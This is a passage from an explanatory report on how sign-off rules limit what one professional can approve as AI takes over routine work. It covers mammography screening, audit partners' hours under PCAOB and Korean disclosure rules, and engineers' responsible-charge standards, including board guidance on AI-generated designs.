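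The radiologists' workload was 63.6 percent lower under the automated strategy. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to the trial's abstract, recalls were 14.8 percent higher in relative terms and the strategy failed the noninferiority test, meaning the trial did not show that the increase stayed within the limit the researchers had set. AuntMinnie, however, describes the recall rate as noninferior. The increase came from ordinary digital mammography, while recalls stayed stable among women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image.

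The main fear about automatic clearance is that the software will clear a cancer that a person would have seen. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested software approved for sale in Europe on Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021. The 70 percent with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.8 percent. If nobody had read those examinations, screening would have missed one of these cancers for roughly every 6,700 examinations cleared. In 12 of the 107 cases, both radiologists had independently found the examination suspicious, giving it a score above 2.

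The low-scoring group also included 625 cancers that appeared between screenings, about a third of all such cancers. Radiologists had missed these too, so automatic clearance would not have caused additional harm, but it would not have prevented any either. Missing 107 cancers in a million examinations is a small loss compared with the gain in Spain, where one extra cancer was found per 1,000 women. But the two results come from different programs and software, and the net effect depends on how well radiologists use AI on the examinations they still read.

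*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, which modeled 100,000 British women invited to screening at age 50, found that replacing both human readers with AI was very likely the most cost-effective option. For the 163,016 women first invited in 2024, the estimated saving was £26 million a year, compared with the program's spending of about £199 million in 2024–25. The paper cautions that these figures depend on assumed gains in accuracy that are small and might shrink in ordinary clinics. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, notes that an earlier analysis of more than a million examinations found AI working alone equal to a single radiologist, but mainly in studies of past images or of test sets with an unusually high share of cancers.

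Current rules generally keep at least one person involved. England's program would have to change its guidelines even to let AI replace the second reader, and when Kelly and colleagues did their study, its computer system could not record AI results automatically. Hovda and colleagues think AI can replace at most one of two radiologists under current European guidelines and their reading of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They add that nobody has yet defined what "overseen" means in this setting, and that a looser definition might allow software to clear low-risk mammograms alone.

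The definition of oversight could matter more for staffing than any improvement in the software. If a person must look at every image, a million examinations need about 10 radiologists to read them. If a person may instead audit a sample, as Wisconsin's pharmacists do with 5 percent of a qualified technician's checks, radiologists could read only a twentieth of the cleared examinations. For now, British researchers are testing a smaller step. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites will compare AI with the human second reader.

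## Audit partners: hours per engagement

Auditors measure workload in hours because company audits vary too much in size for a simple count, which works for radiologists reading mammograms because mammograms are much alike. In *Audit Under Pressure*, a study of listed companies in South Korea, a quarter of the audits took 912 hours or less and another quarter took 2,044 or more. For a sign-off rule, the hours of the partner who answers for the audit matter most, because they limit how many audits one person can sign.

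### Two partners and the team below them

An audit is an accounting firm's examination of a company's annual accounts, and it ends in an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The engagement partner signs the opinion and is accountable for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024), which includes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)'s explanation of a new disclosure rule, describes the American requirements. The partner must supervise the team with due professional care and determine that the evidence supports the team's conclusions. In a 2017 disciplinary case, the PCAOB concluded that this duty includes ensuring that the team performs every required procedure.

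A second senior auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, evaluates the team's most important judgments and must agree before the firm issues its report. The reviewer needs enough expertise to have led the audit, but may not make decisions for the team. An audit needs two approvals, like a mammogram in Norway, but the reviewer does not repeat the lead auditor's work. The PCAOB expected the reviewer's hours to barely change its figures.

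Audit partners sit at the top of a pyramid of managers, senior auditors and juniors. Juniors test transactions and collect data, seniors supervise them and carry out the harder procedures, and the partner sets the strategy and challenges the team's assumptions. Unlike a pharmacist, who approves each prescription, an audit partner relies on several layers of people who have already reviewed each other's work.

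Audit firms must name the engagement partner on Form AP, which they file with the PCAOB for each audit of a public company, and investors can look up the name. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2016), which represents audit firms, the requirement applies to audit reports from January 31, 2017 onward.

The form also has a 5 percent threshold, which applies to other accounting firms that worked on the audit, not to the partner. Suppose a foreign affiliate contributes 8 percent of the total hours and three other firms contribute 2 percent each. The lead firm must name the affiliate and report its share, but for the other three it need only report their number and their combined 6 percent. PCAOB staff (2025) listed wrong answers about this threshold among the common errors in smaller companies' audits. The form has no entry for the engagement partner's hours, and its total excludes the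 quality reviewer's.

Anyone can count the Form APs that name a partner, but the count gives only the minimum number of engagements the partner works on, because it omits private clients and audits on which the partner was the second reviewer.

### How many hours partners put in

Since a law took effect in November 2014, listed companies in South Korea have had to disclose their auditors' hours by rank, which the American form omits. *Audit Under Pressure* uses these figures, collected by hand, for 11,023 audits of nonfinancial companies from 2017 to 2022.

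| Rank | Average hours per audit | Middle half of audits |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 212 | 86 to 282 |
| Seniors (all ranks between partner and junior) | 1,357 | 616 to 1,355 |
| Juniors | 383 | 0 to 441 |
| Total | 2,144 | 912 to 2,044 |

Partners therefore contributed about 10 percent of the hours. The three ranks add up to only 1,952 hours, perhaps partly because the researchers limited extreme values separately for each row. Partners' share of that sum is 10.8 percent. A few very large audits pull up the averages, so the average total is higher than the total for three-quarters of the audits.

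Junior staff worked surprisingly few hours. At least a quarter of the audits had no junior hours, and the middle ranks did most of the work.

The partners' share of hours also varies widely between audits. *Does Engagement Partners' Effort Affect Audit Quality?* (Kim, 2021) covers 6,340 Korean audits from 2014 to 2017. In the middle half of them, partners worked between 4.3 and 18.6 percent of the hours. The highest share was 51 percent.

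The American figure is similar. *Audit Under Pressure* cites research by Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2021) in which partners worked less than 12 percent of the audit team's hours on average. That figure includes lead, reviewing and other partners, so the signing partner's own share must be smaller.

The hours can also be used to estimate roughly how many engagements a partner has the capacity to sign, though not how many partners do sign. If a partner had 1,600 hours a year for audits and no other partner worked on them, the Korean average of 212 hours would allow 7.5 audits. A partner whose audits took 86 hours each could sign 18, and one whose audits took 282 could sign five. Training, administration and the search for new clients lower the number, while sharing the 212 hours among several partners would raise it.

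The timing of audits may limit partners more than their total annual hours do. Of the 13,762 company-years from which the Korean study drew its sample, only 226 had a fiscal year that did not end in December. Auditors typically signed about 75 days after the year ended, so nearly every audit reaches its last stage in the same weeks, much as many operations start at the same time in the morning.

If half of a partner's hours on each audit fall within those 75 days, a partner with 7.5 average audits would have to work 800 hours in less than 11 weeks, or about 75 hours a week. At 50 hours a week, the partner could handle only five audits. A firm can reduce the peak by doing more of the work before the year ends, which is why the PCAOB also wanted firms to publish what share of their hours they work before and after year-end.

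### Whether busy partners do worse audits

Regulators worry that a partner with too many clients will pay too little attention to each. In the SEC notice, the PCAOB interprets the research to mean that excessive workloads can make partners less effective, but may affect them less than they affect junior staff.

Choi, Bae and Lee (2020), in *Partner workloads, audit quality, and rank hours*, found that busier partners had higher audit quality on three common measures in Korean audits from 2014 to 2016, the opposite of what regulators fear. Their audits also cost more and took more hours in total. The partners put in fewer hours, while their seniors and juniors put in more.

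This result does not show that giving a partner more clients improves the audits. Firms probably give more clients to their better partners, and clients may seek those partners out, so a heavy workload may be a sign of ability. The result also came mainly from partners outside the Big Four, the four largest accounting networks. Among Big Four partners, workload seems to have made little difference. Choi and colleagues describe the relationship as still in dispute.

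Research on the partner's share of hours points weakly in a different direction. Kim measured audit quality by discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and that the company's circumstances do not explain. High values may mean that managers have inflated the profit. Discretionary accruals were lower when the partner worked a larger share of the hours. Kim estimates that raising the share from 4.3 to 18.6 percent would lower them by about 0.5 percent of the company's assets. This effect is hard to see outside a large sample, because the middle half of companies differ by up to about 8 percent of assets.

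The evidence on overworked teams is more worrying than the evidence on busy partners. *Audit Under Pressure* reports that Christensen and colleagues found lower audit quality where teams had heavier workloads, particularly if team members had poor performance ratings or worked more than 60 hours a week. A partner with many clients may therefore do well if each client has a rested and capable team. The studies do not show what would happen if partners took on more clients with smaller teams, as automation could lead them to do.

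It is also unclear what partners contribute. *Audit Under Pressure* quotes a 2023 essay by Francis, an audit researcher who had come to believe that partner-led teams may be the most important factor in audit outcomes, but who said nobody knows why partners matter. If they matter because of their judgment at a few critical moments, counting their hours will miss most of their contribution.

### South Korea's standard audit hours

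South Korea introduced standard audit hours, a benchmark for how long the audit of a given company should take, rather than a cap on how much a partner may sign for. The hours were part of the tighter audit regulation that followed a November 2018 amendment to the External Audit Act. Such a benchmark makes it harder for firms to win clients with shorter, cheaper audits.

Audit hours and fees both rose. In the *Audit Under Pressure* sample, the average audit grew 31 percent, from 1,840 hours in 2017–2019 to 2,412 in 2020–2022. The Korea Economic Daily (2023) gives a similar average of 2,447 hours for 2021. The caption gives this as a 44 percent rise in one year, which is hard to reconcile with a 31 percent rise between the two three-year periods.

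The researchers estimate that fees rose by about 68 percent. A typical audit's hours rose by roughly a third, so clients also paid over a quarter more per hour. Some of the money went to accountants' pay. The newspaper reports that the average salary at the Big Four's Korean firms reached 134.2 million won (about $105,000) in fiscal 2021, 2.5 times the 2017 level, and links the increase to the tighter rules.

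It is uncertain how much of this the standard hours caused. The researchers attribute the increase in hours to the COVID-19 pandemic, which forced auditors to work remotely and made clients' finances riskier. But the new regulation was taking effect over the same years, so comparing the two periods cannot separate the two causes. The study also cites Kim and Jeong (2022), who found that adopting standard hours improved audit quality.

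The researchers also estimate that junior hours rose by 49 percent, senior hours by 28 percent and partner hours by 21 percent, after accounting for differences between companies. The plain averages rank the increases the other way round:

| Rank | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 173 hours | 246 hours | 42% |
| Seniors | 1,160 hours | 1,531 hours | 32% |
| Juniors | 353 hours | 408 hours | 16% |

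One likely reason for the conflict is that the estimates use logarithms of hours. Many audits had no junior hours, and on a logarithmic scale a change from zero to a few hours counts as an enormous increase. The plain averages are a better guide to how much work one signer can cover, although the mix of companies and audit firms changed between the periods.

On those averages, a partner with 1,600 hours could sign 9.3 audits a year before 2020 and 6.5 afterwards. Regulation and the pandemic together cut that capacity by about 30 percent, so signing the same number of audits takes about 42 percent more partner time.

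A minimum number of hours also becomes a problem when software shortens the work. If software does in a minute what took a junior ten hours, the audit may fall below the minimum even though nobody has skipped anything. Regulators would then have to lower the minimum as the tools improve, or auditors would have to spend the time on something else. Spending it on something else could make audits better, for instance if partners used the time to question estimates, but auditors could also end up working hours only to satisfy the rule.

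### The American rule on partners' hours

The PCAOB's rule of November 21, 2024 would have given American investors some of the information Korean investors have. Its origins go back to a Treasury advisory committee that reported in 2008. The rule covered audits of "accelerated filers", roughly the larger public companies, and would have applied to periods beginning on or after October 1, 2027. Firms would have reported in eight areas, some only for the firm as a whole and most for each audit as well. Two of the eight directly concern partners' workloads.

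Partner and manager involvement is the hours worked by partners and managers divided by total audit hours. In the PCAOB's example, partners and managers work 1,400 of the 3,900 hours on one company's audit, or 36 percent. They work 625 of 2,500 hours and 300 of 1,500 hours on the audits of two smaller clients. The firm as a whole reports 2,325 of 7,900 hours, or 29 percent.

The second, workload, is the average hours partners and managers work each week, reported by quarter. It covers all their work, not just the audit in question. Firms would have reported the engagement partner's workload separately for each audit, so an investor could have seen whether the partner was working 45 or 70 hours a week in the busiest quarter.

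The PCAOB asked whether to publish the engagement partner's share of the hours separately. Two commenters were in favor, one because the engagement partner signs the opinion. Most others thought a separate figure would add complexity but little information. The PCAOB agreed, so it would have published only the combined figure.

Investor groups supported the rule, while Bramwell (2025), in *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics*, counts many of the largest American accounting firms among its opponents, along with the profession's national institute, the AICPA. Many of the larger firms accepted some figures for the whole firm but generally opposed figures for single audits. They had several reasons:

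- readers without inside knowledge of an audit would misinterpret its numbers;
- the audit committee, the group of company directors that hires the auditor, was the right audience, since it could ask questions;
- collecting the data would cost too much and distract teams from auditing;
- disclosure could bring lawsuits and reveal confidential information.

Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member who cautiously backed the proposal, raised the objection about distraction against a planned metric on the hours that senior staff spend on the riskiest areas (Center for Audit Quality, 2024). The PCAOB dropped that metric from the final rule, along with three other areas of metrics. The AICPA also warned that the rule could drive small and medium-sized firms out of public company auditing, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025).

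Hours by rank have been public in South Korea for a decade, and American firms already add up total hours for Form AP, which weakens the argument about cost. The argument about misinterpretation is stronger. In *Audit Under Pressure*, audits with more partner hours were more likely to involve a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Partners probably spend extra time on troubled companies or find errors others missed, but a careless reader could conclude that they make audits worse.

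The PCAOB answered that investors had found similar disclosures useful. Firms had made the same complaints about naming the partner on Form AP, yet people searched that data more than 333,000 times in 2023. Those searches show that people are curious about the names, but not that they would interpret a percentage correctly.

The rule needed the SEC's approval and never took effect. The PCAOB withdrew it on February 11, 2025 (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025), the PCAOB had talked with the SEC, whose outlook had changed sharply under the Trump administration, and wanted any final version to have the SEC's support. The project stayed on the PCAOB's agenda at the time. According to Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency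 Rules*, it was unclear whether a revised version would appear in the next four years.

### When software does the staff's work

Audit firms had not shrunk by the time AI agents could do much of their routine work. PCAOB's *Registered Firm Staffing Trends* (2025) reports that staffing at the firms it regulates grew over ten years, both in absolute terms and relative to the revenues of the public companies they audit. The number of accountants without a CPA license, the US qualification for public accountants, grew about twice as fast as the number with one, so there were more unlicensed accountants for each person licensed to sign. These figures include staff who do no public company audits, so they are only a rough guide to staffing on those audits.

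Software could reverse this without changing how much a partner can sign for. If a partner works 200 hours on a 5,000-hour audit, the partner's share is 4 percent, near the low end of the range Kim found. If tools then remove half of everyone else's hours, the total falls to 2,600 and the partner's share rises to 7.7 percent. The partner still spends 200 hours on each audit and can still sign eight in 1,600 hours. The table repeats the calculation with the average Korean audit.

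| | Audit of 5,000 hours | Average Korean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's hours | 200 | 212 |
| Everyone else's hours, before and after | 4,800 → 2,400 | 1,932 → 966 |
| Partner's share of hours | 4.0% → 7.7% | 9.9% → 18.0% |
| Other people's hours per partner hour | 24 → 12 | 9.1 → 4.6 |
| Audits one partner can sign in a year | 8 → 8 | 7.5 → 7.5 |

The staffing formula uses the same partner review time before and after, so the number of signers doesn't change. A thousand average Korean audits need about 132 full-time partners in either case, while the rest of the staff falls from about 1,210 people to 600. The sign-off rule therefore protects partners' jobs but does little to protect other staff.

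A partner can sign for more audits only if the tools save the partner's own time. If they saved a quarter of it, the Korean partner could sign about ten audits a year. If questioning the software's results instead added a tenth to the partner's time, the number would fall below seven. The busy partners in the study by Choi and colleagues freed up time by passing work to seniors and juniors, which is harder if the firm has cut those jobs. Software could do some of that work, but somebody still has to check it, and in most firms seniors do that.

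Tools seem unlikely to remove hours evenly across the ranks. Juniors do the most routine work, but in Korea they account for less than a fifth of the hours and an even smaller share of the cost. *Audit Under Pressure* reproduces standard billing rates from a Big Four firm, which run from 150,000 won an hour for a junior to 450,000 for a partner. At those rates, removing every junior hour from the average audit would lower the bill by only about 12 percent. Larger savings would have to come from the seniors, who also review most of the detailed work.

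Junior auditors are also future partners. *Audit Under Pressure* describes feedback from more experienced colleagues as critical to their training. A firm that automates junior work will need another way to train them. Otherwise, it could run short of people qualified to sign audits years after automation has saved it money.

American audit rules still describe supervision as people overseeing other people. When the PCAOB proposed its metrics, one commenter objected that AI could change how firms staff audits and that the definitions assumed today's hierarchy. The PCAOB replied in the SEC notice that firms would probably keep the three levels of partner, manager and staff for the foreseeable future. Its definition of the audit team lists accountants, other professional staff and certain specialists, but not software. The engagement partner must still see that the team performs every required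 procedure, including those done with a tool.

The PCAOB also defended hours as the unit, since it knew of no other commonly accepted way to track auditors' work. But as in the examples above, a partner's share of hours can rise just because software has replaced staff. South Korea publishes each rank's hours as well as the total, so investors there can see whether a partner's share rose because the partner spent more time on the audit or because other people spent less.

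## Engineers: responsible charge, a rule without a number

Engineers, like audit partners, have no legal cap on how much work one of them may sign for. They are limited instead by responsible charge, the standard that requires a licensee to have personal control over the work and knowledge of it before sealing it.

A seal is a physical or electronic stamp that a professional engineer (PE) puts on drawings, calculations and reports with a signature and date. Under Alabama's rule, reproduced in the law firm Baker Donelson's survey of state sealing laws, a seal means that the engineer prepared the document, had responsible charge of its preparation, or reviewed another licensed engineer's document closely enough to take responsibility for it. Drafters, junior engineers and software can therefore do much of the work, but the engineer who seals it must have controlled how they did it.

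### What the engineer must do before sealing

The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* (section 404.1) requires an engineer in responsible charge to make, or review and approve, every engineering decision that could endanger life, health, property or public welfare. These decisions include which alternatives to investigate and which design standards, materials and test methods to use. The engineer may approve a decision remotely, but must do so before anyone acts on it. Before using design criteria or recommendations from someone else, the engineer must decide whether they apply to the project.

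California also requires the engineer to be able to answer questions from competent engineers licensed in the same branch, in enough detail to leave "little question as to the engineer's technical knowledge" of the work. The engineer must show that they made or approved the decisions and knew enough to do so, but does not have to defend them as if in court. Being the most senior person in an office does not satisfy this requirement.

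North Carolina's rule 0701 has four requirements, according to Tripp, in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, an article by the state engineering board's lawyer. The engineer must:

- have the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and use it while the work is in progress as well as at the end;
- know personally the scope, limitations and special requirements of the work;
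- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions;
- accept full responsibility.

The engineer also has to keep calculations, drawings and other records that prove all this. *Professional engineers* (New Jersey Administrative Code, section 13:40-9.1) similarly requires records that show regular and effective supervision. Under that section, supervision is inadequate if a "limited, cursory, or perfunctory review" of plans replaces direction and quality control.

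A quick look at finished drawings fails these tests even when the drawings contain no visible mistake. For example, a junior engineer might design a floor for ordinary offices when the client plans to fill it with heavy filing cabinets. The calculations may be correct for the assumed load, so an engineer who checks only the finished drawings would find nothing wrong. An engineer who had set the load at the start would have asked what the floor was for.

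The profession calls such sealing "plan stamping". Hawaii DCCA's *Notice Regarding Plan Stamping* (2025), from the department that houses the state's licensing board, defines it as certifying any document that the licensee neither prepared nor supervised. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that reviewing drawings after they are prepared, without having been involved in the design, is not responsible charge. NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping* describes a case in which an engineer sealed an alarm maker's plans after designing an interface to connect the alarm to existing speakers. NSPE's ethics board concluded that he did not have responsible charge of the maker's work, because he had no part in the initial design and no control over the maker's changes to its drawings.

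Not all states go this far. O'Beirne (2024), in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, contrasts Virginia with Maryland. Virginia requires critical examination of other people's work both during and after its preparation. A Maryland appeals court held in 1997 that an architect may seal a drawing after reviewing and approving it, without having supervised every aspect of it. The case is old and concerned architects, but an engineer who wanted to approve finished AI designs in bulk would have an easier argument under Maryland's wording than under Virginia's.

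### One office per engineer, and no limit on drawings

The California, North Carolina and New Jersey rules set no maximum number of projects, drawings or staff. Alabama comes closer to having a number. Every office there that offers engineering services needs a resident engineer who directly supervises its work, according to *The Standard* (2025), the newsletter of the state licensing board (BELS). The resident engineer must be an employee and can be linked to only one office, so a firm with five offices needs five resident engineers.

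That is a cap of one office per resident engineer, stricter than Florida's limit of four primary-care offices per supervising physician. Like Florida's limit, it does not restrict how much work each office does. A firm that produced all its designs with software in one place could meet the requirement with one resident engineer, however many designs it sold.

California requires each state or local agency to have at least one licensed engineer in responsible charge of each branch of engineering it practices, according to the copy of the state's code on LegalFina. A city with civil and electrical work needs someone for each, but the law does not require a third engineer when the workload doubles.

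### North Carolina widens who may be supervised

Until May 2024, North Carolina engineers could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees. The old rule also required the licensee or an employee to handle all client contacts, control the finances and oversee training. These conditions loosely tied an engineer's output to the size of the firm, since taking on more work meant hiring more people.

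The amended rule removed the word "employee", so an engineer may now seal work by subcontractors and other outsiders. Tripp argues that the engineer's responsibilities have still increased, because hiring people and supervising them poorly no longer satisfies the rule, and the engineer must keep records showing how they exercised control.

The change replaced a practical limit on volume with a burden of proof. An engineer could now take in drawings from twenty outside firms, but whether that is lawful depends on how well the engineer knows each project, which the board can judge only by investigating. Tripp recommends ten questions from a former board member, none of which has a numerical answer. They include whether the engineer was involved from start to finish, trained the people doing the work, and spent enough time during the work to understand the details.

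### What large volumes imply in minutes

Few engineers or architects publish how much they seal. O'Beirne recalls an online post by the head of an architecture firm who said he sealed five to ten projects a week and was in responsible charge of all of them. Over 40 five-day weeks, that is 200 to 400 projects a year, or four to eight hours for each if he did nothing else. O'Beirne found it hard to see how one person could do this properly. The figure is second-hand and concerns an architect, but it suggests how low the limit may be for whole buildings.

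The table applies the same 1,600-hour year to larger numbers. Only the top two rows come from O'Beirne's example.

| Plans sealed in a year | Time available for each |
|---|---|
| 200 | 8 hours |
| 400 | 4 hours |
| 1,600 | 1 hour |
| 5,000 | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10 minutes |
| 20,000 | 5 minutes |

An engineer signing 20,000 plans a year would have about as long for each one as federal law allows a cytologist for a slide. The cytologist receives a slide ready to examine, but the engineer is also supposed to have controlled the plan's preparation.

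Software changed the work behind an engineer's seal long before AI. For example, technicians use design software to lay out roof trusses, the triangular frames that hold up most new American house roofs, and engineers seal the resulting drawings. MiTek (2025), whose engineers seal designs for truss manufacturers, wrote to its customers that describing this process inaccurately could lead to unfounded accusations of plan stamping. The description matters to the company because the arrangement is lawful only if the engineers have responsible charge of the designs.

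The number of seals an engineer applies can understate the number of drawings approved. A 1999 article in SBC Magazine, a trade publication, reported that most states let an engineer seal one cover sheet instead of every truss drawing. If each house needs 40 different drawings, an engineer who approves ten houses in an eight-hour day applies only one seal every 48 minutes but has 1.2 minutes for each of the 400 drawings. These figures are illustrative, as no state board or trade group seems to publish the real ones.

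A short review can be reasonable for a truss because the software repeats a well-understood calculation. The greater risk is in the information entered into it. In STRUCTURE magazine (2019), an engineer described a project where a technician had chosen the wrong type of truss to rest on the main girder trusses, which put the load in the wrong place. The drawings were sealed, but the girders would have been severely under-designed if the engineer had not reviewed the project thoroughly. He wrote that the stamp had given "a false sense of security". The mistake would not have been visible on the girder's drawing, because the calculation used a load that did not match the building.

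According to SBC Magazine's *Sealed Truss Placement Diagrams Revisited* (2009), the truss engineer on a house answers for the single truss on each drawing, but normally not for the diagram that shows where the trusses go, because someone outside the engineer's supervision draws it. This keeps the truss engineer's task small enough to do in volume. Someone else then has to check whether the pieces fit together, and on a small house there may be nobody to do that.

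### Solar plans sealed from photographs

Engineers can also seal rooftop solar plans quickly and remotely. The published disciplinary cases concern single houses, but the routine they describe would work at any volume.

A contractor in Minnesota hired an engineer who lived in California to draw up plans for a house. According to the Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design's *Stipulation and Consent Order*, the engineer did not visit the house and worked only from the contractor's photographs. He signed the plans in September 2022. Soon after the contractor began drilling into the roof, the owner found wet insulation in the attic.

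Another engineer then inspected the house and found that the plans showed roof trusses, but the roof had rafters. Nothing indicated that anyone had analyzed whether the rafters could carry the panels. The panels would also have covered 64 percent of the roof. When panels covered more than 33 percent of a roof, the state's code required a clear strip of at least 36 inches on both sides of the ridge for firefighter access, and the plans showed 18 inches.

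The engineer told the board that his firm had checked the photographs against the drawings, prepared the calculations and emailed them back "like we normally do for all of our projects". The board concluded that he had done substandard work that damaged the house. It revoked his license but suspended the revocation, fined him $7,000 and ordered two hours of ethics training. California had already put him on probation for incompetence and for aiding an unlicensed engineer.

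Professional Engineers Ontario, the provincial regulator, reported a similar case in its *Summary of Decision and Reasons* (2024). An engineer returned an installer's first drawing of a roof unsealed. The installer then prepared two more, with different roof dimensions and a different pitch. The engineer sealed both without visiting the house, relying only on what the installer had told him. The changed dimensions should have prompted him to ask which set was right.

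Both failures were about facts on site, and faster design software would not have prevented either. If checking the roof in person takes two hours with travel, one engineer can cover at most 800 houses a year. If the engineer relies on photographs that take ten minutes to check, the maximum is 9,600. The rules do not require a visit, so the choice between these methods is left to professional judgment until something goes wrong, even though it changes capacity twelvefold.

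Boards learn about most bad plans only when someone complains. Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, reports that North Carolina's board had 164 cases in fiscal 2025 and that 47 percent of its engineering cases came from members of the public. About 48 of all cases, or 29 percent, concerned engineers, roughly one for every 700 licensed engineers. Raybon (2025), in *Regulation in the AI Era*, reports that Florida's board renewed 41,603 licenses in the year to June 2025, issued 17 final orders and suspended two licenses. These totals cover every kind of misconduct, so cases about poor supervision must be rarer still.

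The penalties are modest too. The sanctions table published by the Texas Secretary of State lists a reprimand and $1,500 for sealing work that the engineer neither performed nor directly supervised. At a hypothetical $100 a plan, an engineer would earn that back with fifteen plans. Losing a license would cost far more, but boards seldom take one away.

Problems can therefore grow large before a board acts. ENR's *Florida Board* reports a 724-count complaint against a man accused of signing inspections with his father's seal since the father died in 2018. The alleged offense is forgery rather than weak supervision, so the case doesn't show how much work a real engineer can review. If the allegations are true, however, no licensed engineer was responsible for hundreds of approvals. Engineering New Zealand's *Complaint upheld against JB Hall regarding consenting concerns* reports that an engineer's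 poor work left a significant number of homeowners having to pay for reviews of their houses, and that many of them could not get insurance.

### What engineering boards say about AI

North Carolina's board applied its existing rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved on July 16, 2025. An engineer who uses AI must keep direct control of the work, oversee all the data that goes into the system, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. They may use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and should keep records of inputs, outputs and the checks they ran. The board also advises against using AI on projects outside the engineer's existing competence.

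The reproducibility requirement could be light or very heavy. If the engineer only needs to be able to redo the design, perhaps with conventional software, the requirement excludes people who do not understand the work and adds no time per item. If the engineer must actually redo each design, AI saves almost no time. The guidelines use the word "capable", which favors the lighter reading, whereas Evans's slides for the same board read "Work must be reproducible without AI". Neither document requires the engineer to repeat every calculation.

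Boards objected to engineers not understanding their software before generative AI became common in design. The Texas engineering board's *November 14, 2024, Board Meeting Disciplinary & Administrative Actions* (2024) lists an engineer whom another state had disciplined for sealing inadequate plans that were not under his responsible charge and for lacking adequate knowledge of the software behind a type of concrete design.

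In August 2025, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings the state boards together and writes model rules for them, adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI. According to NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025), the statement is meant to address ethical concerns and ensure responsible use as the technology develops. It does not bind the states, which write their own rules.

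The council's newsletter for June 2026 has an article headed as an AI framework for licensing, but it is one person's proposal. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board and a doctoral candidate in structural engineering, sets out four principles:

- AI is a tool, so an investigator should ask whether it was the right one, used properly and under professional oversight;
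- the technology is moving faster than the law, and guidance will be inconsistent for a while;
- guardrails make the tool usable and are not an obstacle to it;
- firms should begin with administrative tasks such as scheduling and summaries before AI touches anything that an engineer will seal.

She also advertised a council webinar on AI for boards' enforcement staff, with the motto "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". The comparison is useful but limited, because an engineer can ask an intern why they chose a beam and watch them improve over a summer, and an intern does not produce a thousand designs overnight. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists the motions for the council's August 2026 meeting. No motion's title mentions AI, although many give only the number of the rule to be amended.

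Florida's board has expressed more doubt. In October 2025 Raybon, its executive director, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced, and who is responsible if the design fails. She answered only the second question. Under Florida law, responsibility falls on the licensed engineer in responsible charge, as it does when a firm sends the drafting overseas. The board's chair, Denise Ramsey, was more optimistic about what AI can do for engineers, and invited them to suggest standards for the board's rules.

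### Can one engineer take charge of AI designs in volume?

The standard arguably scales because California's regulation concerns engineering decisions, and many designs of the same kind share the same decisions. An engineer could choose the codes, materials, load tables and safety margins for solar panels on ordinary rafter roofs, test the software on cases with known answers, and have it reject any house outside those limits. The same decisions would govern every house that passed, and the engineer could explain them to another engineer at any time. California expressly allows an engineer to take charge of a site-specific adaptation of an earlier design, provided that the engineer controls and answers for the decisions.

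Software also makes some of the duties easier. It can record every input, change and approval, which few design teams do. An engineer who learns how one system fails can apply that knowledge to all its output, but has to learn each new junior's mistakes separately. Suppose that, with such software, 90 percent of plans need two minutes to confirm the inputs and 10 percent need an hour of ordinary engineering. The average is 7.8 minutes, and one engineer could seal about 12,300 plans a year, compared with 1,600 if every plan took an hour.

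The opposing argument relies on the words "personally aware" in North Carolina's rule. The engineer must know each project's needs, limitations and special requirements, and learning them takes time however fast the software draws. If verifying the facts about a house takes 30 minutes, the engineer can seal at most 3,200 plans a year, even if the design takes no time. The two-minute check in the scaling example is enough only if somebody reliable has already verified the facts, which nobody had done in the Minnesota and Ontario cases.

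AI also leaves little time for control during the work. A team may take weeks over a design, giving the engineer many chances to step in, but an AI system might finish in a minute. Unless it stops for approval at the important decisions, the engineer sees only a finished product, and NSPE says that reviewing a finished product does not count as responsible charge. Setting limits in advance answers part of this objection, because the engineer makes the recurring decisions before the software starts. It does not help with decisions that the software makes for the first time on a particular project. If a preset limit is wrong, the error repeats in every plan that relies on it.

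The scaling argument is convincing for narrow, repetitive products whose inputs someone has checked, but weak for a bridge or a hospital, where most of the important decisions are specific to the project. On such projects, AI may shorten the drafting without much changing the engineer's own hours, just as an audit partner's hours may change little when the staff's work shrinks. The number of plans an engineer may properly seal would then depend on how many new decisions each plan contains, and a daily cap on plans would be too loose for hospitals and too strict for trusses.

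Boards could test a high-volume engineer without such a cap. O'Beirne notes that a firm's time sheets may become evidence of how long the engineer spent on review. A board could divide those hours by the number of plans sealed to get the average time per plan, then pick several plans at random and ask the engineer about the decisions in each. An engineer with a sound process for 12,000 similar roofs should be able to answer by pointing to the limits they set and the record of who checked each roof, even if they don't remember the houses.

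## Early arrangements for signing off AI output

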